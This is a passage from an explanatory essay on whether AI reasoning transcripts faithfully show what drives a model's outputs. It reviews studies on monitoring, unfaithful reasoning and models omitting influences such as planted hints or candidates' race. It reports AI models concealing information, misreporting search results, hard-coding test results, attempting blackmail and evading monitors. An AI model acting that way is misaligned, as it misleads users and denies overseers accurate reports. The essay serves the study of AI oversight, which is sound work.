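Suppose c is 0.001 and the sentence about the recording takes 10 tokens. The penalty for writing it is 0.01, so it has to improve the accuracy of the forecast by more than that to be included. A fact that is hard for the model to recall may do so, because writing helps with recall. A fact the model can easily recall and use within a single pass probably won't. A penalty on length would therefore tend to remove the facts that are easiest for the model to use, however much they matter to the reader.

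Raters could create a third incentive. Suppose people or another model give low marks to any transcript that mentions a recording, hoping to discourage tampering. The predictor doesn't choose the plans, so it can improve its marks only by changing what it writes. Training then reinforces the transcripts that happened not to mention the recording. An agent that chose its own plans could respond by tampering less, but it could also learn to stop mentioning the recording. Giving high marks to alarming transcripts would create the opposite incentive, and the predictor might start reporting recorders that don't exist.

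The arguments about length and raters are predictions from how reward works, not experimental results. There is some evidence that training can teach a model to omit facts for a reason unrelated to deception. Anthropic describes two cases in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report it published with that model. Both involved early versions of the model, which Anthropic was testing with an automated auditor. The auditor is another model that plays the user and simulates the results of any software tools.

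In the clearer of the two cases, the model was looking through files on a simulated computer. The auditor made a formatting mistake, so the model saw two versions of the same file. One contained harmless advice about using the system, and the other contained instructions for escaping containment and avoiding retraining. The model described the file to the user as a note with helpful tips and didn't mention the second version.

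In the other case, the model searched for news about interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team during a scandal. The model told the user that the field was making progress, as if the search had shown this. This went beyond omission because it misreported the search results.

Anthropic thinks the most likely cause was training against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or file for a model to follow. This training taught the model to ignore suspicious or malformed output from its tools and not to mention it, which Anthropic says is currently the aim of much of the training. One side effect of this defense was that the user never heard about the escape instructions.

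The omissions in these cases could have been intentional. Anthropic examined the model's activations in the news case and found an active feature that it interprets as "holding back one's true thoughts". It saw a similar pattern in some ordinary training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored an injected instruction to write in capitals. Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to represent its silence as concealment from the user, and called this undesirable. However, a feature can be active without causing the behaviour.

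Both cases concern what the model told a user, but Anthropic's review of training data provides some evidence about the reasoning transcript itself. On about 1% of science and technical questions, partly trained versions of the model reasoned in an unfaithful or deceptive way. Typically they argued confidently for one answer and then gave a different one for no clear reason. Anthropic believes the model had most likely recognised the question and recalled the correct answer. If so, the decisive fact was that it had seen the question before.

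This fits the simplest of the three explanations, because reinforcement learning for Opus 4.5 neither rewarded nor penalised the content of the reasoning text, so raters' dislike of alarming transcripts can't have shaped the reasoning directly at that stage. But the model might have inherited a habit of leaving out alarming content, since earlier in training it learned partly from reasoning text that older models had written.

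### What silence tells the reader

An owner who knows all this might become suspicious of omissions. She could argue that if the plan left the sensors alone, the predictor would have written that, so without such a statement she should assume the plan tampers with them.

Economists study this inference in disclosure games, in which a sender with private information decides how much to reveal and a receiver draws conclusions from what the sender holds back. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the classic analyses in 1981. In their set-up, according to *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), the sender can name any set of possibilities that includes the true one, so she can be as vague as she likes but can't make a false claim.

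Suppose that equal numbers of sellers have cars worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, and that each can prove the value of the car at no cost. If nobody offers proof, buyers will pay the average, $3,000. Sellers of the two best kinds of car therefore gain by offering proof. The remaining cars are worth $2,000 on average, so sellers of $3,000 cars now do the same, followed by sellers of $2,000 cars. In the end only sellers of $1,000 cars stay silent, so buyers know that any car offered without proof is worth $1,000. Economists call this process unravelling.

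*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that unravelling is complete only if disclosure costs nothing and the receiver knows that the sender is informed. Ronald Dye dropped the second assumption in 1985. If the sender may have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, a sender with bad news can pretend to have no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) applies the idea to trading records. A sender with poor returns can present a shorter record because the receiver doesn't know how long the full one is. The owner has a similar problem with "Action 3 opens relay 7", because a predictor with no further information about the relay could have written the same sentence.

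These models describe sellers, managers and investors, so they apply to a transcript only by analogy, but the analogy allows a simple calculation. Suppose 10 of every 100 plans involve tampering, and the predictor writes "no tampering" whenever it knows this is true and otherwise doesn't mention tampering. If it always knows, it writes the words for all 90 clean plans, so silence proves tampering. If it knows only half the time, it is silent about 45 clean plans and the 10 tampered ones, so silence raises the probability of tampering from 0.1 to 10/55, or about 0.18.

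More generally, let s be the share of clean plans for which the predictor writes "no tampering". Then:

P(tampering given silence) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − s))

| Share of clean plans with the words "no tampering" (s) | Probability of tampering given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.10 |

The value of s depends on both what the predictor knows and how often it says so. A predictor that always knows whether a plan is clean, but comments on the sensors for only one in 20 clean plans, has an s of 5%, and the owner learns almost nothing from its silence. If it never comments on the sensors, its silence doesn't change the probability.

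She could still reject every plan on which the predictor is silent. With s at 50%, she would lose 45 good plans to stop 10 bad ones, which might be worthwhile if the diamond is valuable enough. But the transcript also omits the door, the alarm, the guards and anything else that could go wrong. If she treated each omission as a warning, hardly any plan would pass.

In the classic games, s rises to 100% because the seller of a good car earns more by proving it is good. A predictor rewarded in training only for its forecasts gains nothing when the owner believes a plan is clean. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that a cost of disclosure prevents unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit. This predictor gets no benefit, so even a small penalty per token could be enough to prevent disclosure.

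A developer could supply the missing benefit by rewarding correct statements about the sensors. But unlike the seller of a car, the predictor can't offer proof of what it says. On simple plans, the owner can check whether "no tampering" is true, and she can also measure s. On plans too complex for her to follow, she would have to assume that the predictor behaves the same way. That assumption fails for the human simulator, which answers correctly wherever people can check but can be wrong elsewhere.

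An agreed rule can also turn silence into a statement. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case described in the encyclopedia, a prospective juror stayed silent and didn't raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer, and he was found guilty of perjury. A developer could adopt a similar rule for transcripts, under which silence about the sensors means that the plan doesn't interfere with them. Leaving out what relay 7 does would then count as a false statement, which a truth check could catch only if the checker already knew about the recorder.

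## What checks on the text can and cannot detect

The three sentences about relay 7 pass a check for truth, so the owner might look for a stricter one. She could demand plainer prose, have another model reword the transcript, or examine it step by step. All three methods rely only on the text and are limited for the same reason.

### Two predictors, one transcript

Let x be the input (the plan and the footage so far), c the transcript, y the forecast and w the predictor's weights. The check computes its verdict from the input and the transcript, but the forecast also depends on the weights:

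verdict = V(x, c)

y = f(x, c, w)

Suppose two predictors are given the same plan. One knows that relay 7 switches the monitor to a recording. The other wrongly believes that the relay stops a motor that shakes the camera, and it has also missed the thief. Both write that action 3 opens relay 7, that the image will then be steady, and that it will show the diamond. Since x and c are the same for both, the check passes both or fails both, and the owner doesn't learn which one knew about the recording. Giving the check the forecast as well wouldn't help, because the forecasts are also the same. If the check supplies part of the reward in training, that part is the same for both predictors, so it doesn't favour either.

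A checker with the wiring diagram could still catch the tampering and reject the plan, whichever predictor wrote the transcript. But the plan already specifies that action 3 opens relay 7, so the owner would learn about the recording from the diagram, not the transcript.

Someone who wants to defend text checks can reject any of three premises:

1. The model can use the fact without writing it.
2. Knowing the fact leaves the transcript unchanged.
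3. The check has nothing to go on except x and c.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, in effect denies the first premise for dangerous tasks. His proposed safety case would have developers show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities without a transcript, and that monitoring can detect any the transcript gives it. This is a reasonable plan for long schemes, which have to pass through the text somewhere.

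However, a model may need its transcript without needing to write a particular fact in it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, distinguish several meanings of "necessary". A model may need the transcript to reach its answer, but not to process the fact a monitor is looking for. It may need the transcript to process that fact, but the processing may appear only as a slight bias spread over steps about other things. Or it may have to devote many consecutive forward passes mainly to the fact. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work in the last case if there are enough passes. Recalling what relay 7 does takes only one lookup, so it doesn't fall into that case.

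The second premise is more vulnerable. Two predictors with different beliefs may write the same text about one plan, but they are unlikely to do so about ten thousand plans. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that models have little control over their transcripts, which makes a perfect match even less likely. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, suggest training a classifier on pairs of transcripts, one that contains the reasoning a model actually used and one that only looks plausible. If the two kinds differ in style, the classifier could learn the difference. But it is not yet known whether such classifiers would learn anything meaningful, and researchers can build the pairs only if they already know which reasoning the model used.

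The third premise fails if the owner does more than read the transcript. She can also edit it and run the predictor again, or examine the predictor's activations.

### What each constraint removes

Requiring text that reads as if a person wrote it removes gibberish and private shorthand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a model grade transcripts for legibility, including whether they stay in the language of the prompt. The sentences about relay 7 would score well for legibility because they are ordinary English.

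Another check is to have a different model paraphrase the transcript before the predictor uses it. One sentence might become "The third action opens relay 7, after which the picture holds still with the diamond in view." If the original's choice of "steady" over "still" was a code, the paraphrase destroys it. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so whatever the transcript omitted is still missing.

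Checking each step became prominent through work on mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and others at OpenAI had people label individual steps in a model's solutions, then trained a second model to predict the labels. The second model picked out correct solutions more reliably than a model trained only on final answers. Such checks catch false steps and contradictions. Barez and colleagues give the example of a transcript that states a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides. The model corrected its mistake without mentioning it, but the inconsistency is visible in the text.

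No step about relay 7 is false. A strict checker could flag the unexplained jump from an open relay to a steady image, as it might in a proof. But a checker that flagged every such gap in a forecast about a building would reject almost every honest transcript.

A developer can directly require a transcript to be complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores coverage from 0 to 4, with 4 for a transcript that contains all the reasoning the model needed. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests models as judges of reasoning, includes a prompt with worked examples in which the task is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A transcript that names the Pythagorean theorem and shows the calculation scores 4. One that shows the full calculation but doesn't mention the theorem scores 3, and one that starts from the square root of 25 scores 2.

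These scores compare the transcript with the judge's estimate of what the task requires, which may not be what the model did. A model that got the answer by recalling the 3-4-5 triangle, then wrote out the theorem anyway, would score 4. A judge without information about what relay 7 does has no basis for marking anything as missing. Barez and colleagues call such unwritten routes to an answer "latent shortcuts" and say that only methods that examine the model's internals can detect them, since the text can be entirely coherent.

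The remaining option is to penalise suspect content, but this can remove the mention of a behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. Korbak and colleagues value transcripts partly because developers don't usually train them directly, so transcripts may show what a model has learned to keep out of its answers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the transcript, but it has also disclosed that graders did read transcripts during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

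### Editing the transcript and running the model again

A year after Tamera Lanham called for tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, she and others at Anthropic published some in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023). They changed a model's transcripts and checked whether its answers changed. The model had 175 billion parameters and took eight multiple-choice tests, with transcripts that averaged four sentences.

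In the first experiment, the researchers cut each transcript short after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with half the text, or none, its answer didn't depend on the rest. Having the transcript changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

In the second experiment, the researchers corrupted one sentence and let the model continue from there. One problem asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers' mistake generator changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and answered 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. On this problem, at least, it was following its own text. The eight tests ranked in almost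 the same order as they had for truncation.

Paraphrasing the transcript hardly affected accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. Replacing the transcript with dots did not improve accuracy over answering immediately, although some later models do benefit from filler. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, so the larger model could more often reach its final answer without the text.

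The two outcomes of such a test aren't equally informative. If the owner deletes the whole transcript and the forecast stays the same, the predictor can make that forecast without written reasoning, but it may still have used the text when it had it. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several routes to an answer. A model asked for the square root of 144 may still answer 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12", because it can recall the answer another way.

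If the forecast does change, she learns that the text affects it, but she can't conclude that nothing else does. Suppose she edits "relay 7" to "relay 8" and the predictor now forecasts an empty pedestal. This is a good result on the corruption test. But the forecast changed because the predictor used the facts that relay 7 starts a recording and relay 8 doesn't, neither of which appears in the transcript.

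*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) used truncation and corruption tests to show that models rely more on what they write when they split a question into smaller ones. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished transcript mainly follows the explicit statement of the answer, such as "the answer is X". A corruption test may then find where the transcript states the answer but miss steps that helped the model reach the answer when it wrote them.

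Crude edits can also understate how much a sentence's content matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to deter models from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other transcripts had almost no effect. When the researchers instead regenerated the text at that point until the model itself produced a sentence with the right meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail disappeared. Models also tend to bring back a deleted idea, so removing one sentence may not remove its content.

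Another approach alters the model instead of its text. It trains the weights until the model has "unlearned" one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes when the model responds without writing out its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that this test and the older ones often give conflicting results for the same transcripts, and there is no settled way to decide between them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats all current measures as proxies, because nobody has an independent record of the model's real reasoning to compare them with. Lanham and colleagues noted the same limitation in 2023.

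### What a reader can predict from the text alone

A stronger test is whether the output follows from the text. The owner gives the transcript to a separate reader and asks it to predict the forecast. If the reader is much less certain than the predictor, the predictor was relying on something the text doesn't contain.

She first has to delete "It will show the diamond", or the reader will copy it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) took this precaution when giving written reasoning to a second model. Removing every sentence that stated the answer left most of the benefit. When the researchers swapped in cues for a wrong answer, the second model followed them only about 6–8% of the time. Readers can therefore use the substance of a transcript, at least in that set-up.

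Suppose the predictor gives a clear image of the diamond a probability of 0.99. The reader sees only "Action 3 opens relay 7. The image will then be steady", and gives it 0.60. The usual measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who uses the reader's probabilities when the predictor's are correct:

0.99 × log₂(0.99 / 0.60) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01 / 0.40) ≈ 0.66 bits

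A gap of 0.66 bits shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. It might be the recording, or the fact that this camera has never failed in ten years, since either could raise a reader's probability from 0.60 to 0.99.

A small gap is even less conclusive. If the reader is another copy of the predictor, its weights contain the same fact about relay 7, so it also gives 0.99 and the divergence is zero, even though the owner still doesn't know about the recording. A weaker reader avoids this problem but may fail to follow a complete transcript. Ideally the reader would reason as well as the predictor but have only the owner's information, and nobody has a way to build such a reader on demand.

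Hidden knowledge can also determine which true things the predictor writes. Suppose it writes this instead:

> The camera sits on a steel bracket. Its lens is clean. Action 3 doesn't touch the camera or its power supply.

All of this is true. A reader might put the chance of a clear image at 0.98, which reduces the divergence to less than 0.01 bits. The transcript now predicts the forecast almost perfectly, but for unrelated reasons. The test measures whether the reader can predict the picture on the monitor, but the owner wants to know where the diamond is. Zaman and Srivastava make the related point that a transcript can let an observer reproduce a model's answer and still omit the cue that caused it.

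Experiments have found this kind of selection, though not with tampering. When a prompt contains a hint about the answer, the hint can act directly on the answer or indirectly, by changing what the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava measured the two routes separately. With c for the transcript the model writes without the hint and c′ for the one it writes with it:

direct effect = p(hinted answer | hint, c) − p(hinted answer | no hint, c)

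indirect effect = p(hinted answer | no hint, c′) − p(hinted answer | no hint, c)

The indirect effect was often about as large as the direct one, even though the transcript c′ never mentioned the hint. Macar and colleagues moved such transcripts sentence by sentence into a prompt without the hint, and the model shifted gradually towards the hinted answer, with no single sentence causing the shift. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted transcripts.

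Bürger and colleagues found something similar without planting hints. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to diagnose thyroid conditions that it almost never got right without written reasoning. A patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" at least 24%, but the model almost never wrote this in its transcripts. The researchers then took transcripts written without one of these facts and added the fact just as the model settled on a diagnosis. This reproduced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come earlier, through what the model wrote. The tasks were harmless and the models small, but the results are good evidence that a fact can influence a transcript throughout without being stated in it.

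### Letting only the text determine the output

Instead of testing whether the output follows from the text, a developer can try to force it to. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, had a model read a question and write a transcript, then hid the question and made the model answer from the transcript alone. The reward was the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer over what an untrained copy achieved from its own transcript:

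reward = ln p(answer | transcript) − ln p₀(answer | untrained copy's transcript)

A further penalty kept the writing close to the original model's. Before training, the model did sums by listing all the numbers and stating a wrong total. After training, it added the numbers one at a time, because it would no longer have access to them when it answered.

The comparison below is with a version trained the same way that could still see the question.

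| Test | Before training | Question visible | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Harder word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |

The loss averages under 4 percentage points, but ranges from nothing on arithmetic to 13 points on the exam questions. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the loss for a frontier system is unknown. This loss fits the old objection that restricting how a predictor thinks makes it predict less well. Developers can also use more computing time to get readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model thinking for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier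 to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

The method did make the models rely more on the text. Corrupting a transcript lowered their performance more than it did for models that could see the question. Other models, including the much older GPT-2, could also use the transcripts, so the transcripts probably contained no elaborate code.

But hiding the question removes only x from what determines the output. The model that answers has the same weights as the model that wrote the transcript, so y still depends on c and w. When the answering model reads "Action 3 opens relay 7", it can recall the recording and forecast a clear image. Viteri and colleagues also assume that the model can't work out the answer while it is still reading the question, so it has to reason in the transcript and not just store a conclusion there. That is plausible for long sums, but recent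 models can make an inference of two or three steps without writing out the steps, so the transcript could hold little more than the result.

Excluding the influence of the weights as well requires that the answer be produced by something with no knowledge of its own. Viteri and colleagues mention an earlier method in which the model rewrites a question as code for a computer to execute, so the output follows from the text. This works for problems that people can formalise, which excludes most forecasts about what will happen in a building with a thief inside. The model also still chooses what to put in the program, so it could write a single line that prints a picture of a diamond.

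### What a complete transcript would contain

To remove all these difficulties by writing down everything that influenced its forecast, the predictor would have to transcribe its entire forward pass, as Bürger and colleagues observe. In Gemma 3 1B, 26 layers each output 1,152 numbers, for a total of 29,952 at every position. Reporting them would take at least that many tokens for each token explained, and the forward passes that wrote the report would produce more numbers to report.

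A transcript of the whole computation would be useless to read. Barez and colleagues argue that a model computes along many paths at once, whereas a written account follows one, so some loss is inevitable. They ask for a transcript that works as a simplified causal model and includes everything critical to the conclusion, even if it doesn't mirror the computation. Bürger and colleagues similarly ask for the "key influential factors", but concede that "key" is underspecified.

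They therefore substitute something they can measure. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gives an answer when a certain fact is in the prompt, and p₀ the probability when it isn't. The share of answers that the fact must have influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If p₁ is 0.60 and p₀ is 0.45, R is 0.25, so at least a quarter of the transcripts that reach this answer should include a statement that the fact played a part. Bürger and colleagues apply the measure only when p₁ − p₀ exceeds 0.08, reasoning that a fact with a tiny effect may have merely tipped a close decision. Another researcher could reasonably choose a different cut-off. A model could also get a perfect score if its transcripts listed every fact in the prompt as influential, which would leave the reader no better informed.

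The measure works because researchers can delete a sentence from a prompt. Deleting a fact from the weights, such as what relay 7 does, is harder. Unlearning methods attempt something similar, but someone has to specify what the model should unlearn, and an owner who could specify that would already know about the recording.

A fact can also matter to the reader without affecting the output. Suppose a plan lets the thief replace the diamond with a glass copy that looks the same on camera. The predictor correctly represents the stone as glass and gives a clear image a probability of 0.99. It would have given the same probability if it had represented the stone as real. The difference is zero, so this measure does not require the predictor to mention the glass, even though that is the one thing the owner wants to know.

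## Experiments on influences that transcripts leave out

The standard way to find out what transcripts omit is to compare a model's answers with and without a fact in the prompt, as Bürger and colleagues do. Researchers add or change one thing in a question and run the model many times on both versions. If the answers shift by more than chance would explain, the change caused the shift, because nothing else differs. The researchers then read the transcripts from the changed version and calculate the articulation rate, which is the share that state that the change influenced the answer.

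### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and others used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before developers began training models to reason at length. In one experiment, they ordered the answers in the prompt to favour one option. The models chose that option more often, but their written explanations didn't mention the order.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic applied the test to the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Reasoning models learn in training to write a long transcript before they answer. A typical hint in such tests is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that as few as 25% of transcripts in this study acknowledged some types of hint.

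Young ran a larger test on 12 open-weight models. He paired 498 exam questions with six kinds of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Of roughly 35,000 responses, he kept the 10,506 in which the model chose the hinted answer over the correct one. He then searched the transcript and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

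| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Transcript omits the hint | 48 | 1,236 |

The hint was missing from the transcript in 12.2% of cases and from the final answer in 67.2%. On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, which made A the right answer. It then noted that the answer key gave C and chose C, giving only the letter as its final answer. On a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's final answer supported the hinted option with a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in its transcript.

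Young's method can't establish that transcripts are far more informative than Chen and others found, despite the 12.2% figure. For the metadata hint, Young counted any transcript that contained "metadata", "source" or "tagged". For a hint about how a grader would mark the question, "evaluation" was enough. Such words can easily appear for other reasons in these transcripts, which are often more than 4,000 tokens long. A model can also mention a hint only to dismiss it, or compare its answer with the hint after reaching it independently.

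For the professor hint, Young counted "professor", "expert" or "authority" in 97.5% of the transcripts behind these answers. But in an earlier paper on nearly the same responses, he used another language model to judge whether the transcripts acknowledged the hint's influence, and the rate was 53.9%. Keyword matching can also undercount by missing a paraphrase such as "the person who asked seems knowledgeable".

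None of the 819 final answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, but many were a single letter, which left no room to mention it. Young also doesn't describe a comparison with the same questions asked without hints, so some models may have made the same mistake anyway. His data are good evidence that transcripts contain much that final answers leave out, but weak evidence for how often a transcript omits an influence.

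Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the uncertainty. Only 36% of the transcripts that Zaman and Srivastava's judge marked as acknowledging the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of those that did. It still agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, because most transcripts didn't acknowledge the hint and the judge usually got those right.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

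Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied an influence that is less artificial than a professor's opinion attached to an exam question and could affect real people. They asked models to decide whether to interview a job candidate, and changed only the details that signalled race or gender, such as the name on the résumé. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate.

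With short, simple prompts, the models showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Both open and commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed this pattern. Even without a candidate's name, membership of an alumni network from a historically Black college could be enough to produce the bias.

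In the transcripts, the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for these decisions and didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks also altered the parts of the models' activations that represent race and gender, which cut the gaps to below 2.5% in every case. This is good evidence that the models were using race and gender, not just details that varied with them.

A reader who saw only one of these transcripts would probably not notice the bias, because lack of experience is an ordinary reason to reject a candidate. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions about the same résumé under different names.

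Macar and colleagues looked for the bias in the wording of the transcripts. They had Qwen3-8B assess eight résumés for an information technology job and collected 500 transcripts for each résumé under each name. Some remarks made rejection more likely, such as that the candidate's earlier job was more senior, or that the candidate was bilingual, which had little to do with the job. The model made such remarks at different rates for different names, and these differences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men.

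That figure comes from a statistical model, and the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Still, it suggests that most of the bias acted through the text. Each remark could be true of the résumé, but the candidate's race and gender influenced which remarks the AI wrote.

### Whether the model needed its transcript

In most hint experiments, the model could have answered without writing anything, since a task like following a professor's opinion requires no working out. Scott Emmons and others argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that this explains the omissions. They propose that the model has already computed its answer internally and adds the transcript afterwards as a justification. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to reason in the text, where a monitor can find it, because a forward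 pass allows only a limited number of serial steps. They tested this by telling models to evade a monitor, and the models succeeded only when given detailed strategies or repeated attempts.

Independent evidence indicates that models often settle on an answer before they stop writing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a transcript, they used the model's activations to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this estimate exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the answer yet. Commitment and text matched on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the estimate had stopped changing but the transcript continued as if the model were still deliberating. Replacing the text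 of these steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers.

The estimate relies on an approximate conversion of intermediate activations into words. It also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong answer would not count as committed. The models may still have needed their transcripts. Commitment and text tended to match less well where writing improved performance more. A model may need the first half of its transcript to reach an answer and then write a second half that changes nothing.

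Emmons and others' account also predicts that omissions should disappear when the model has to write out its reasoning to use the factor. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested this with seven reasoning models. In one task, the models chose between two everyday options, such as two airlines. A passing remark that one airline had faced criticism for its labour practices made models switch to the other. A monitor given the transcripts and the exact remark to look for detected its influence in 12% of the switches.

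Duzan and Stickland then replaced such remarks with chains of statements scattered through the prompt. For example, one company operates the airline, that company hires a second to handle baggage and ground services, and the second company was fined for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were longer, with 6 links for most models and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so the models could connect the airline with the fine only by reasoning in writing. Detection rose to 51%.

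This large improvement supports the idea that necessary reasoning is easier to monitor, but the monitor still missed about half of the switches. It may have missed some of them because it received only a summary of the transcript for the three Claude models.

Detection also depended heavily on the task. When a remark influenced which programming library a model chose, the monitor nearly always found it, even without a chain of thought. In the everyday choices, detection fell from 16% to as little as 5% when the prompt included the kind of additions developers use to keep a model focused, although the remarks still influenced the models. A developer who tells a model to concentrate on price and convenience may therefore stop it from mentioning a remark that still influences its choice.

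### Levels of necessity

In an October 2026 reply to Emmons and others, Bürger and colleagues arrange the meanings of "necessary" into four levels. At Level 0, the model may not need the transcript at all. At Level 1, it needs the transcript to reach the answer but may not need it to use a given factor. At Level 2, it needs the transcript for both. At Level 3, it also has to spend many consecutive passes mainly on the factor.

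One example of Level 1 is a model that has to write a difficult computer program. It needs its transcript to understand the task and work out that it can't succeed honestly. It can then decide in a single pass, without further reasoning in the transcript, to cheat by writing the expected test results directly into the program.

Bürger and colleagues tested Level 1 with their thyroid records. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten diagnoses using 22 details about each patient. They kept only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately, so the transcript could hardly be justifying a diagnosis the model had already reached. They then deleted one detail at a time and compared about 2,000 transcripts generated with the detail in the record to 2,000 generated without it.

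Their score compares the articulation rate with R, the smallest share of answers that a detail must have influenced. Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis in 60% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then

R = (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1/3

In 1,000 runs with the detail, 600 reach the diagnosis. The model would have reached it about 400 times without the detail, so at least 200 of the 600 depended on it. If the articulation rate is 0.05, 30 of the 600 transcripts state the influence. The score is

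score = min(1, articulation rate / R) = 0.05 / (1/3) = 0.15

This equals 30 divided by 200. A score of 1 means that transcripts state the influence at least as often as the calculation requires. The true number of influenced diagnoses could be anything from 200 to 600, because the model might use the patient's sex every time but often reach the same diagnosis from other evidence when that detail is missing. The calculation also can't show which transcripts the detail influenced, because chance can change the answer between runs.

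On the thyroid records, the scores for the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry were close to zero. The values of R, 19% and 24%, are averages over only those patients for whom the detail made a large enough difference to measure. On a second set of records with 48 possible diseases, the model also mentioned the influence of sex and age much less often than the calculation required.

Many transcripts open by listing the patient's details, but the judge separated details that were merely repeated from those used in the reasoning. Counting mentions was therefore less of a problem here than in Young's study. The judge's labels matched the researchers' own on 93–95% of the items they checked.

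These results are a serious problem for the claim that if a model needs its transcript, the transcript can be monitored. Adding the patient's sex just as the model settled on a diagnosis reproduced little of its effect, so a simple one-pass explanation doesn't fit either, and the omission belongs at Level 2.

Bürger and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The normal range for a laboratory value can differ between men and women, so the model may use the range for the patient's sex without writing this down. A human doctor might do the same, and a colleague reading the notes would probably not object. The model may also reason about the patient's sex in its activations, or the detail may slightly bias many steps. The experiments don't show which happened.

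The original argument may still hold at Level 3. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and others very likely tested tasks of this kind, and an elaborate plan to rob the vault would probably qualify too.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

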